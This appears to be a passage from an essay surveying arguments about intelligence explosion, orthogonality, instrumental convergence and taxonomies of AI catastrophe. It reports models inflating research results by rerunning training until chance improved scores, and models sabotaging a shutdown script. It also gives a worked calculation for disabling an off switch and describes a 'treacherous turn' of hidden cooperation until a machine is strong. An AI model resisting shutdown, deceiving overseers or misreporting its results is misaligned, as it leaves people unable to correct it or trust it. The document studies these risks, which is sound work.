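So far, events have looked more like what Hanson described. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks models on a scale that combines many tests. An OpenAI model led in December 2024, a Google model in March 2025 and another OpenAI model that April, each only a few points above the last. But developers are sharing less freely. When outside evaluators examined Anthropic in 2026, the company blacked out much of the evaluators' evidence, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

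### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against the idea of accelerating progress in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article for *Technology Review*. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast superhuman machines by extending the trend in computer hardware. Allen and Greaves said that faster computers would not be enough without matching software, which would require a scientific understanding of how human thought works. They thought this understanding gets harder to extend as it grows, because the more closely scientists look at a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need. They called this the complexity brake. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

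Kurzweil replied that Allen and Greaves had exaggerated the complexity of the brain. The genome contains the instructions for growing one, and he estimated that they would compress to about 25 million bytes, less than many ordinary programs. This reply is not very convincing on its own, because short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. But later events supported him on a narrower point. Allen and Greaves were right that hardware alone would not be enough, but they were wrong about what else was needed, since engineers built language models that write software and prove theorems without first working out how people do these things.

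Self-improvement could still slow down, since research on machines that nobody understands can also get harder. The philosopher David Thorstad developed this argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs very good evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom had supplied little. He also gave several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find. One slow step can hold up a process even if all the others speed up. Physical limits will eventually stop chips from shrinking. And in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly steady improvements.

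Thorstad's best-known evidence comes from economists who found that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling regularly took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. He is surely right that a fixed team of researchers would have slowed down. But in an intelligence explosion the machines are the researchers, so each improvement adds to the research effort. Transistor counts that double every two years rise about a million-fold over four decades. If research ability had risen even a small fraction as much, it would have outrun the extra difficulty. Nobody knows what that fraction would be, because doubling the transistors on a chip does not double the ideas it can produce. The figures don't settle whether *k* is above or below 1, and I. J. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

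The bottleneck argument is harder to answer. If engineering takes up half the time in a research project and machines make the engineering 1.6 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.23 times faster. Even if machines make the engineering instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. An intelligence explosion therefore requires machines to speed up nearly everything, including choosing the experiments and running them.

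### Can AI do AI research?

By 2026 people could test the premise directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI asked whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. They gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access. Neither had seen the human paper, which describes a way for a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method appeared to reach 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5 made no useful improvement.

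Both models then exaggerated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training did better but still fell short of it, so finding the right idea was not the only difficulty.

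*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies. Researchers gave agents the main question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to judge the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Agents are better at engineering than at open-ended research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the results in one collection of published research in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later.

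These tests are evidence against a machine redesigning itself alone, at least in 2026. They are weaker evidence about people and machines working together, which is how Bostrom expected the process to begin. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much the company's models were speeding up its research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

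Even at the middle of the range, a tool that doubles researchers' pace and then stays the same produces faster but steady growth, not an explosion. For an explosion, the tool has to keep making researchers faster as they improve it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this very well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding and thinks self-improvement could be less than a year away, but notes that Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

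A lower estimate from earlier in the year shows how bottlenecks might limit progress. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the gain in engineering speed at 1.6 times but the gain in overall progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The gain in overall progress is smaller because engineers are only some of the people involved, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and part of the progress comes from spending more on computing and data.

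How much AI progress comes from spending matters for Good's argument, because even very intelligent machines could not build a new chip factory quickly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports from inside Anthropic that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Laboratories can use a better algorithm in the next model without building anything, so each improved model could help find the next improvement. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. People find better algorithms largely by running experiments, and the number of chips would still limit how many experiments a laboratory of brilliant machines could run.

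Public measurements do not show which effect is stronger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The acceleration came from the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On Epoch AI's combined scale, the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without this kind of reasoning. This looks like one large improvement in method, followed by progress at a constant rate. METR's estimate is higher partly because it could include models that Anthropic had not released.

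*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure as models improve. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, and its August 2026 risk report covered the models it had in mid-July. In November, nearly four months after that date, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

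## Why a machine could have any goal, and why most goals would be dangerous

A machine that improves quickly leaves people little time to correct a bad goal. Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" offers one thesis on why the goal might be bad and another on why the machine might resist correction. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence does not necessarily bring good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different goals would still be likely to protect themselves and gather resources.

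### The paperclip maker

Bostrom introduced his best-known example in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. He imagined a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It harms people without any hostility toward them, because their bodies and farmland contain material it can use and its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

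In 2012 Bostrom added examples of machines that count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate the decimals of pi for ever. He argues that such goals seem implausible for an intelligent machine because the only minds we know well are human. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were almost identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. He borrows a comparison from Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman and didn't consider whether an alien would find her attractive. Someone who assumes that every intelligent machine will value kindness may be making the same mistake.

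Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He says "more or less" because there are some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

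The thesis depends on Bostrom's narrow sense of "intelligence" as skill at planning. He illustrates it with a man invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way unless they fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute this but says the man could still be an excellent planner. For example, he might compare dentists, book the cheapest for a Tuesday and decline the anaesthetic in advance.

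Some people use "intelligence" to include good judgement about what is worth wanting. The thesis is false by definition if the word is used that way, but the paperclip maker is just as powerful. Bostrom chose a narrower sense that leaves out this judgement because he wanted to know what such systems would do, whether or not we call them intelligent.

### Armstrong's three steps

A year later Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong defended a more careful version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He began with scientists, whose morals have ranged from Darwin's humanitarianism to Newton's vindictiveness and the crimes of Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare unit in the Second World War. Armstrong admitted that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent cannot function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe or if it needs twenty years to check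 what the goal is. He therefore claimed only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is simple enough to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

Armstrong first considered agents that could exist in theory. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, would maximise any reward signal it was given, using the same method whether the reward was for curing diseases or for making paperclips. No computer can run AIXI, but Armstrong imagined giving an agent of this kind the job of designing a smaller machine that could run in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies that such a machine could exist for any goal has to name a goal that no efficient program could ever pursue, even if a whole society spent a million years and vast resources trying to write one. The argument does not quite prove that the program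 exists, but it makes denying this look like a very strong claim.

The second step concerns machines about as capable as people. If engineers can copy a human mind in software, they can build a machine with any goal that some human has had, and people have included saints, serial killers and what Armstrong called "instinctive accountants". He extended the argument to stranger goals by pointing out that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything. A single machine could contain both the threatener and the threatened. A simple program would count paperclips and delete the machine's intelligent part if the count fell too low. The intelligent part, whose main goal is to survive, would then put all its ability into making paperclips.

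In this example, the intelligent part still wants to survive and would disable the counter if it could, so the arrangement lasts only while the intelligent part can't outwit the simple one. Armstrong answered that a human-like mind under such pressure would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors.

Armstrong thought the thesis most vulnerable at the third step, which concerns superintelligent machines that people might actually build. People would probably arrive at such a machine through a long process, such as repeated self-improvement, which might lead to only a few goals. He replied that whoever starts the process has goals and good reason to preserve them. For all superintelligences to end up with the same morality, they would have to do so even when their makers knew about the tendency and tried everything to prevent it. He repeated an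 online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

Armstrong's best argument uses an oracle AI, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions. If a machine of ordinary ability, whose goal is to make paperclips, used the oracle to find out which of its possible actions would produce the most, the pair would behave like a superintelligence with a paperclip goal. So anyone who thinks such a superintelligence is impossible has to think oracles are impossible too. The argument assumes that the oracle will answer anyone, but an oracle that recognised moral truth might refuse, much as today's chatbots refuse to help with weapons.

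He thought he had proved only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the goals of machines people could build, not that the thesis holds for them.

### Would a wiser machine change its mind?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and some realists expect any sufficiently rational being to recognise these truths and act on them. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose, so it must claim a right to them, and to be consistent it must respect the same right in all other agents. András Kornai took this as a starting point for work on the morality of AI. The opening of Gewirth's argument is close to instrumental convergence, because a paperclip maker needs the freedom to make paperclips. But needing something is different from claiming a right to it, and the machine can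 try to stay switched on without believing that anyone ought to let it.

Bostrom's first reply drew on David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. On that view, a machine could believe that killing is wrong and not care. Bostrom added that his thesis would hold even if Hume was mistaken. A strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh any motivation that came from moral beliefs, or a machine might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Its mind might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to belief and desire. Finally, it might lack some special faculty for understanding moral facts and still plan very well.

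This last suggestion fits badly with Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence, which requires a machine to outperform people in nearly every field, including moral philosophy. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made this the centre of their criticism. They reconstructed the case for existential risk as two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They were willing to accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. In the first premise it means general intelligence like ours, only more of it, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, which finds good means to a goal without questioning the goal.

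Müller and Cannon compared a foot soldier, who finds clever ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Programs that play Go already beat every human player, but they threaten nobody because they know nothing beyond the board. A dangerous Go machine would have to think outside the game, as a general does, and realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon asked why a machine able to realise all this would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They called it arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought and rule out the second.

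In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answered that the machine can think about anything we can, but that considering a claim does not mean accepting it. A very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and will conclude that it isn't because the machine is intelligent. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping promises is better than breaking them is also false, except where keeping them helps the machine win.

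Häggström also described what would happen if the paperclip maker did question its goal and considered preserving ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by the number of paperclips they would produce, because it would not yet have changed its mind. Switching to ecosystems would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. He could think of exceptions. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it could find unless the paperclip maker switched goals, and promise a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, if it did. The paperclip maker would then switch, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

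This answers the charge that the case needs two kinds of intelligence. The machine has to know a great deal about banks, switches and people, but all its thinking can still serve one goal. Häggström admitted that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which a moral realist may deny. He wrote that to be reassured, the realist needs objective moral truths to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent to be able to discover them, and whoever discovers them to have to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and people might not be safe even if all three hold. The true morality might consist in maximising pleasure, and a machine that acted on it could replace us with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considered this possibility and suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky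 Way.

Müller and Cannon have better evidence in ordinary human behaviour, since people reconsider their goals and change them. Häggström's explanation was that people are confused about what their final goals are, so they try different ones until something suits them. He may be right, but this helps his side less than he supposed, because a trained neural network has no final goal written down anywhere either and could turn out to be as changeable as a person.

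The two sides disagree less about the practical risks. Müller and Cannon concluded that there was not yet a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, but they thought highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if it were badly designed or badly used.

### Possible goals and likely goals

Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal may still be hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then using it as if it meant that hostile AI was likely. The criticism is fair. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most pages in a library make sense because people wrote them on purpose. Similarly, we could infer little about the goals developers will produce from a count of all possible goals.

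The comparison with a library doesn't fit neural networks well, because their developers choose the training but can't inspect the resulting goal directly. Good intentions therefore protect them less than they protect an author. Even so, the orthogonality thesis only removes one reason for comfort, the belief that intelligence guarantees good goals. Armstrong similarly described its use to designers as mainly a warning against that belief. Bostrom went further and said that a machine caring only about the decimals of pi is probably easier to build than one with humane values. He based this on the difficulty of specifying human values, which the thesis does not establish.

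### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal, such as playing chess, would be dangerous. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", or tendencies that will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. When he presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, in a talk transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he warned that a carelessly designed chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

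Such a robot would try to improve itself, because a better algorithm would help it in every future game. Omohundro thought trying to prevent this was hopeless. If engineers locked the robot out of its own code, it would look for a way around the lock. If they gave it a revulsion to changing itself, it might build a second program to do the thinking it could not do itself.

A self-improving machine would also try to be consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay 10 dollars for each move to a preferred city, spends 30 dollars and ends up where they started. A theorem in economics shows that an agent can rule out all losses of this kind only by behaving as if it maximised expected utility. People correct such faults after somebody has exploited them, but Omohundro expected the machine to look for them in advance and to write its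 goals down as a clear utility function.

Omohundro argued that a machine would protect its utility function from change. If a machine that values books let an arsonist change its goal to burning them, it would go on to destroy everything it now values. He allowed three exceptions. A machine might change its utility function because it had a peculiar goal about what the function should contain. It might delete a part that took up a lot of storage and was unlikely to matter. Or it might give itself a taste for revenge and let others see it, because a visible willingness to retaliate even at a loss to itself can deter attacks.

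Some people hoped or feared that machines would cheat instead, like laboratory rats that press a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and stop eating. A chess robot, for example, could increase the number in its internal register of games won without winning any. Omohundro thought a robot would do this if its designers made a high number the goal, but not if they made winning real games the goal. He passed rather quickly over the difficulty that a machine gets information about real games only through its own records and sensors. Hibbard and Yudkowsky's dispute about smiles was largely about how to give a learning machine a goal about the world rather than about its evidence.

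The robot would also protect itself, because it can't play chess while it is switched off. Good had said in 1970 that cutting the power would be no safeguard. Omohundro's 2013 restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, adds that a machine might spread copies of itself over a wide area, but the original would still want to survive, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. Lastly, the robot would acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal. It could use more processors, and money for chess books and tutors, and would not care whom it hurt to get them.

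No existing chess program does any of this. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects that the goal of such a program has meaning only within its own search through possible moves. Pulling out the plug is not a move, so preventing it can't be part of the program's goal. This is correct about chess programs. But the drives require an understanding of the surroundings as well as a goal, and Omohundro was describing a robot that understands enough to predict what happens when somebody reaches for the plug.

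The legal scholar Peter Salib uses the theory itself to question the drive to self-improvement. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that a machine able to build a more capable successor could not be sure the successor would share its goals, which is the same problem people face now. Omohundro had seen this danger and expected the machine to study itself carefully before going ahead, but Salib thinks it might not go ahead at all. If so, the drive to protect goals would slow the intelligence explosion that Good expected, at least until some machine worked out how to pass on its goals reliably.

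### Bostrom's five goals

Bostrom adopted Omohundro's idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He observed that nobody has a drive to fill in tax returns, but people with very different aims all do it because trouble with the authorities would get in the way. He used the term "convergent instrumental values" instead and named five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He claimed that these would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

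He thought an AI would have a more basic reason to keep its goal than to stay alive. A person would usually rather survive with changed values than die. A program that can copy itself has no such attachment to survival, and would rather let someone delete it and run a faithful copy than continue with a different goal. It might still change its goals to win trust. If other agents can read its code, it could make keeping its promises a final goal so that they could safely make deals with it.

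Bostrom was more doubtful than Omohundro about the need for perfect rationality. He argued that an agent with slightly inconsistent beliefs loses money only if it meets a cunning bookmaker and agrees to bet. He also argued that some agents don't need more intelligence. An agent with reliable expert advisers can do without it, and so can the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it settles on a rock and then digests part of its own brain. Nor does better technology benefit everyone, which is why handloom weavers opposed mechanical looms.

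Bostrom was least willing to make exceptions for resources. Even a machine with no rivals and a modest goal would have reason to keep gathering them. A single space probe that can copy itself could eventually settle much of the reachable universe, and the machine would only have to build the first one. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use the extra resources to build computers for planning and defences around the planet. Bostrom allowed that a machine with poor technology or equally powerful competitors might find that the drawbacks of expanding outweighed the benefits.

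### The price of an off switch

The case for self-preservation comes down to a short sum. Suppose a machine gets one point for every paperclip and expects to make 1,000,000 if it keeps running. There is a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off before it has made any. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects

0.8 × 1,000,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 800,000

Disabling the switch would use up the time and wire for 1,000 paperclips, and would leave it with

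1,000,000 − 1,000 = 999,000

So it disables the switch. It would do so even if that meant making up to 200,000 fewer paperclips. If it meant making only 1,000 fewer, the machine would disable the switch even if the chance of a shutdown were only a little over 0.1%. It does this without having been given a fear of death, and the calculation would be the same if it scored points for diamonds instead. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares the best plans for making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a button pressed and giving thinking beings a happy life. The plans differ, but all of them probably involve moving matter and energy efficiently.

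Some changes to the goal reverse the machine's choice:

| How the machine scores | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| One point per paperclip | 800,000 | 999,000 |
| Counts only the first hour's 100,000, before the owner could reach the switch | 100,000 | 99,000 |
| Loses 300,000 points for disabling the switch | 800,000 | 699,000 |
| Also counts the paperclips of an equally good replacement, which starts at once | 1,000,000 | 999,000 |

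Each repair has a weakness. A machine that cares only about the next hour is no use for long projects. A penalty for preventing a shutdown has to cover every way of doing so, including talking the owner out of it, and writing complete instructions is again difficult. A replacement has to have the same goal, but an owner who switches a machine off because its goal is bad will want to give the next one a different goal. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions other exceptions, such as a machine that aims to use as few resources as possible.

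Giving a machine a limited goal does not reliably solve the problem. Bostrom pointed out that a machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips can never be completely certain it has counted correctly. It may therefore keep checking, and gathering resources for more checks, as long as checking carries no penalty and no other action scores higher. A small penalty for effort would stop it, if the designers thought to include one.

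By the same reasoning, a machine with an excellent goal, such as curing diseases, has as much reason to stay on as the paperclip maker, which might be good for us. Self-preservation and the pursuit of resources become dangerous when the goal leaves out things that people need, which is likely if human values are as hard to state as Yudkowsky thought. People are then potential obstacles because they might interfere, and they live on a planet whose materials the machine could use.

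A machine need not act on this calculation immediately. If its attempt to disable the switch had a 30% chance of failing, and failure meant an immediate shutdown, the attempt would yield only 0.7 × 999,000 = 699,300 paperclips on average, and the machine would do better to leave the switch alone and behave well. Once it was capable enough to bring the risk of failure below about 20%, disabling the switch would become the better choice, even though its goal had not changed. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called such a change the treacherous turn, in which a machine cooperates while it is weak and turns on people without warning when it is strong enough to succeed. A list of such strategies on Econlib (2016) includes persuading the programmers that the machine is friendly and hiding its real thoughts from them.

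### Whether machines would really behave like this

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who were sympathetic to Omohundro's thesis, gave it its most careful early assessment in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). They divided it into a weak claim, that an AI of no special design could develop these drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. They considered the weak claim almost certainly true. Each step, from improving itself to acquiring power, makes the machine better at achieving its goal, so its original programming is enough to explain every step. They also thought the argument was strengthened because critics kept proposing easy solutions that turned out to have flaws.

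Armstrong and colleagues found several hidden assumptions in the strong claim, and used humans as a counterexample to one of them. If AI could have any motive that a human has, as Armstrong had argued, then humans should show the drives too, but many don't. Plenty of people turn down powerful careers, damage their brains for pleasure or avoid becoming more rational, and the Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made a person more fit to serve Satan. Omohundro had cited the 8 billion dollar a year self-improvement industry as support. Armstrong and colleagues replied that people who don't want to improve themselves should then count as evidence against him. A defender of the strong claim therefore has to argue either that machines would differ from these people or that the same people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent, and Omohundro's paper contained no real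 evidence for either.

They also doubted that a machine would rush to become a perfect maximiser of expected utility. People have inconsistent preferences and lose a little money on extended warranties, but they seldom let anyone take all their money. A machine that was equally hard to exploit would gain little from perfect consistency. Becoming a maximiser would also carry a serious risk, because a maximiser sacrifices whatever its utility function omits, and a machine that did not fully understand itself might omit something it valued. The pressure to become one would be strongest among ruthless competitors and weaker in a group whose members had agreed not to exploit one another.

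Finally, Armstrong and colleagues questioned how strong the drives would be. Most agents may want some more resources, but the danger comes from agents that will sacrifice everything else to get them. They thought this plausible for machines with very simple goals, but unproven for others. They recommended treating Omohundro's machine as a simplified case, as economists treat supply and demand curves. Designers can then ask how their own system differs from it and whether the differences make it safer.

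In Bostrom's account, a machine develops such tendencies by working out that they would serve its goal. Training might also reinforce them as habits, without the machine reasoning its way to them. For example, if developers rewarded a model on many kinds of task, a habit of seeking whatever earns a high score might help with all of them, and so grow stronger than a habit that helped with only one.

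Researchers have begun to look for these tendencies in trained models, and one apparent case may have a simpler explanation. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined an experiment in which models had sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems. The sabotage stopped when the researchers told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. They concluded that the models had been trying to follow conflicting instructions, and that explaining the sabotage did not require a drive for self-preservation.

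## How the writers classified the risks

Between 2002 and 2014, writers drew up lists of ways humanity could end, of mistakes programmers make, and of harmful things machines might do. Bostrom's paperclip maker could go on any of the three, and the same disaster often has a different name on each.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) begins by comparing risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car harms one person, who can recover, and genocide destroys a people but not humanity. A thinning ozone layer affects everyone, but people can live with it. An existential risk affects everyone, and humanity never recovers from it.

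He then sorted existential risks by outcome. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, such as an all-out nuclear war. In a crunch, people survive but never reach "posthumanity", by which he meant a civilisation with abilities far beyond ours, for example because a world government permanently stops technological progress. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but achieves only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable, perhaps because one human mind, copied into a computer, improved itself faster than everyone else and arranged the world to suit itself. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses what we value, for example because minds that do nothing but compete outnumber the rest.

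Bostrom listed machines with bad goals among both the bangs and the shrieks. He ranked one of the bangs, "Badly programmed superintelligence", fourth in a rough order of probability, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The programmers had wanted the answer as a means to something else, but they made it the machine's highest goal. In "Flawed superintelligence", a shriek that Bostrom describes in a single sentence, a badly programmed machine takes over and carries out its faulty goals, but some narrow form of advanced civilisation exists afterwards.

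The two entries describe the same mistake with different results, and the boundary between them isn't clear. A bang is supposed to end all intelligent life that began on Earth, but the machine that took the solar system apart is intelligent and came from Earth. Bostrom evidently didn't count it as intelligent life. He admitted that nobody can say which futures are shrieks without first deciding what is desirable.

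Bostrom classified disasters in this scheme regardless of the motive behind them. If a small group controlled the first superintelligence and gave it goals that suited only themselves, the result could also be a shriek, which he listed under repressive world governments. He also noted that accidents and deliberate acts can be hard to separate, because countries that keep large nuclear arsenals ready to fire are choosing to risk an accidental war. He thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, a subjective figure that covers all causes, not just AI.

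### The wrong aim and the wrong code

A list of outcomes shows what is at stake, but programmers need to know the causes of failure to know what to fix. Yudkowsky classified failures by cause in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the finished version of the draft that Hibbard had attacked. A philosophical failure is an attempt to build the wrong thing, so that even success would help nobody. In a technical failure, the machine runs its designers' code faithfully but doesn't work as they think it does.

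Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is an AI programmed to bring about communism. Many early communists were idealists who expected labourers to work shorter hours and be happier. Their choice combined a value judgement, that such a life would be better, with a factual belief, that communism would produce it. An intelligent machine can correct its makers' factual beliefs. One built before Copernicus, for example, could eventually have learned that the Earth goes round the Sun. But if its programmers make communism itself the goal, rather than the better life they expect from it, the machine has no reason to stop when communism makes people miserable. He thought the same would be true of libertarianism or any other favoured system, and he stressed that people who cause huge catastrophes need not be evil or unusually stupid.

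This is a good warning but a slightly odd example of philosophical failure. By Yudkowsky's own account, the revolutionaries had decent goals but were wrong about the facts, so their mistake was choosing the wrong part of their reasoning to program into the machine. Programming a bad goal, such as pleasure alone, would be a purer case.

Yudkowsky's example of technical failure is Hibbard's machine that learns to value smiling faces. Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had chosen him only for using reinforcement learning, which separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, as Yudkowsky's own discussions did. Hibbard's proposal is also a philosophical failure, because smiles are only a small part of what people want. Yudkowsky expected such overlaps. He called the categories informal and fuzzy, and thought that working out what you want often takes deep technical understanding.

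Both categories cover only failed attempts to make a machine friendly. They exclude cases where a company never tried or a general set out to obtain a weapon and succeeded.

### Malignant failures

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted failures by what the machine does. Some failures are harmless, such as a project running out of money. *Malignant AI failure mode* defines a malignant failure as one that ends in an existential catastrophe. Only a project that has got a great deal right can fail this way, because the machine has to be powerful enough to overcome everyone else. With such a machine, even a minor error in the goal could be enough to cause a catastrophe, according to a summary of the book published by the IEET, a technology think tank.

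Bostrom described three kinds of malignant failure. Perverse instantiation means satisfying the stated goal in a way the programmers did not intend, as when a machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a smile. Infrastructure profusion means turning large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for pursuing a goal, harming humanity in the process. A machine told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, might convert the planet into computers to work on it. Mind crime means mistreating computer processes that matter morally. A superintelligence might study human psychology by running trillions of simulated people, detailed enough to be conscious, and delete each one after the experiment.

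Perverse instantiation produces a result nobody wanted. In the other two kinds, the programmers may get exactly what they asked for, such as a correct proof, and the harm comes from how the machine got it. Mind crime could also go unnoticed, because the victims are inside the computer.

The same machine can fail in two ways. According to *Superintelligence 12*, which summarises the chapter, an AI with enough access to its own internal state can satisfy a goal about that state by manipulating it directly. So a machine whose goal is a high reward signal may set the signal to its maximum, which is a perverse instantiation. It may then gather resources without limit to protect the signal, which is infrastructure profusion.

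### The textbook and the survey

Most students of AI were more likely to meet these ideas in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reports that 1,200 universities used the book. Yudkowsky noted that its 2003 edition mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and called for more research soon, which he considered very much an exception in the field. The third edition (2009) cites Yudkowsky. It names Friendly AI as a concern even before the chapter on risks, in a passage that *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* quotes.

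Russell and Norvig list six risks. People might lose their jobs, have too much or too little leisure, or lose their sense of being unique. Some might use AI for undesirable ends, or nobody might be accountable for what it does. Russell and Norvig give each of these five risks a paragraph or two, and spend three and a half pages on the sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race.

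Russell and Norvig trace this last risk to three faults. The machine may be wrong about the world, like a missile defence system that mistakenly detects an attack and launches a counterattack that kills billions. It may have the wrong utility function, such as one that minimises suffering by ending the human race. Or its learning may turn it into something its designers did not intend, which they consider the most serious fault and the only one unique to AI.

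They illustrated the difficulty with learning by describing one machine that cannot revise its values and one that can. A very powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the time fixed in it would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take the vote away from women. But a machine free to revise its values might notice that people think it acceptable to kill annoying insects, partly because insect brains are so primitive, and conclude that it is acceptable to kill people for the same reason.

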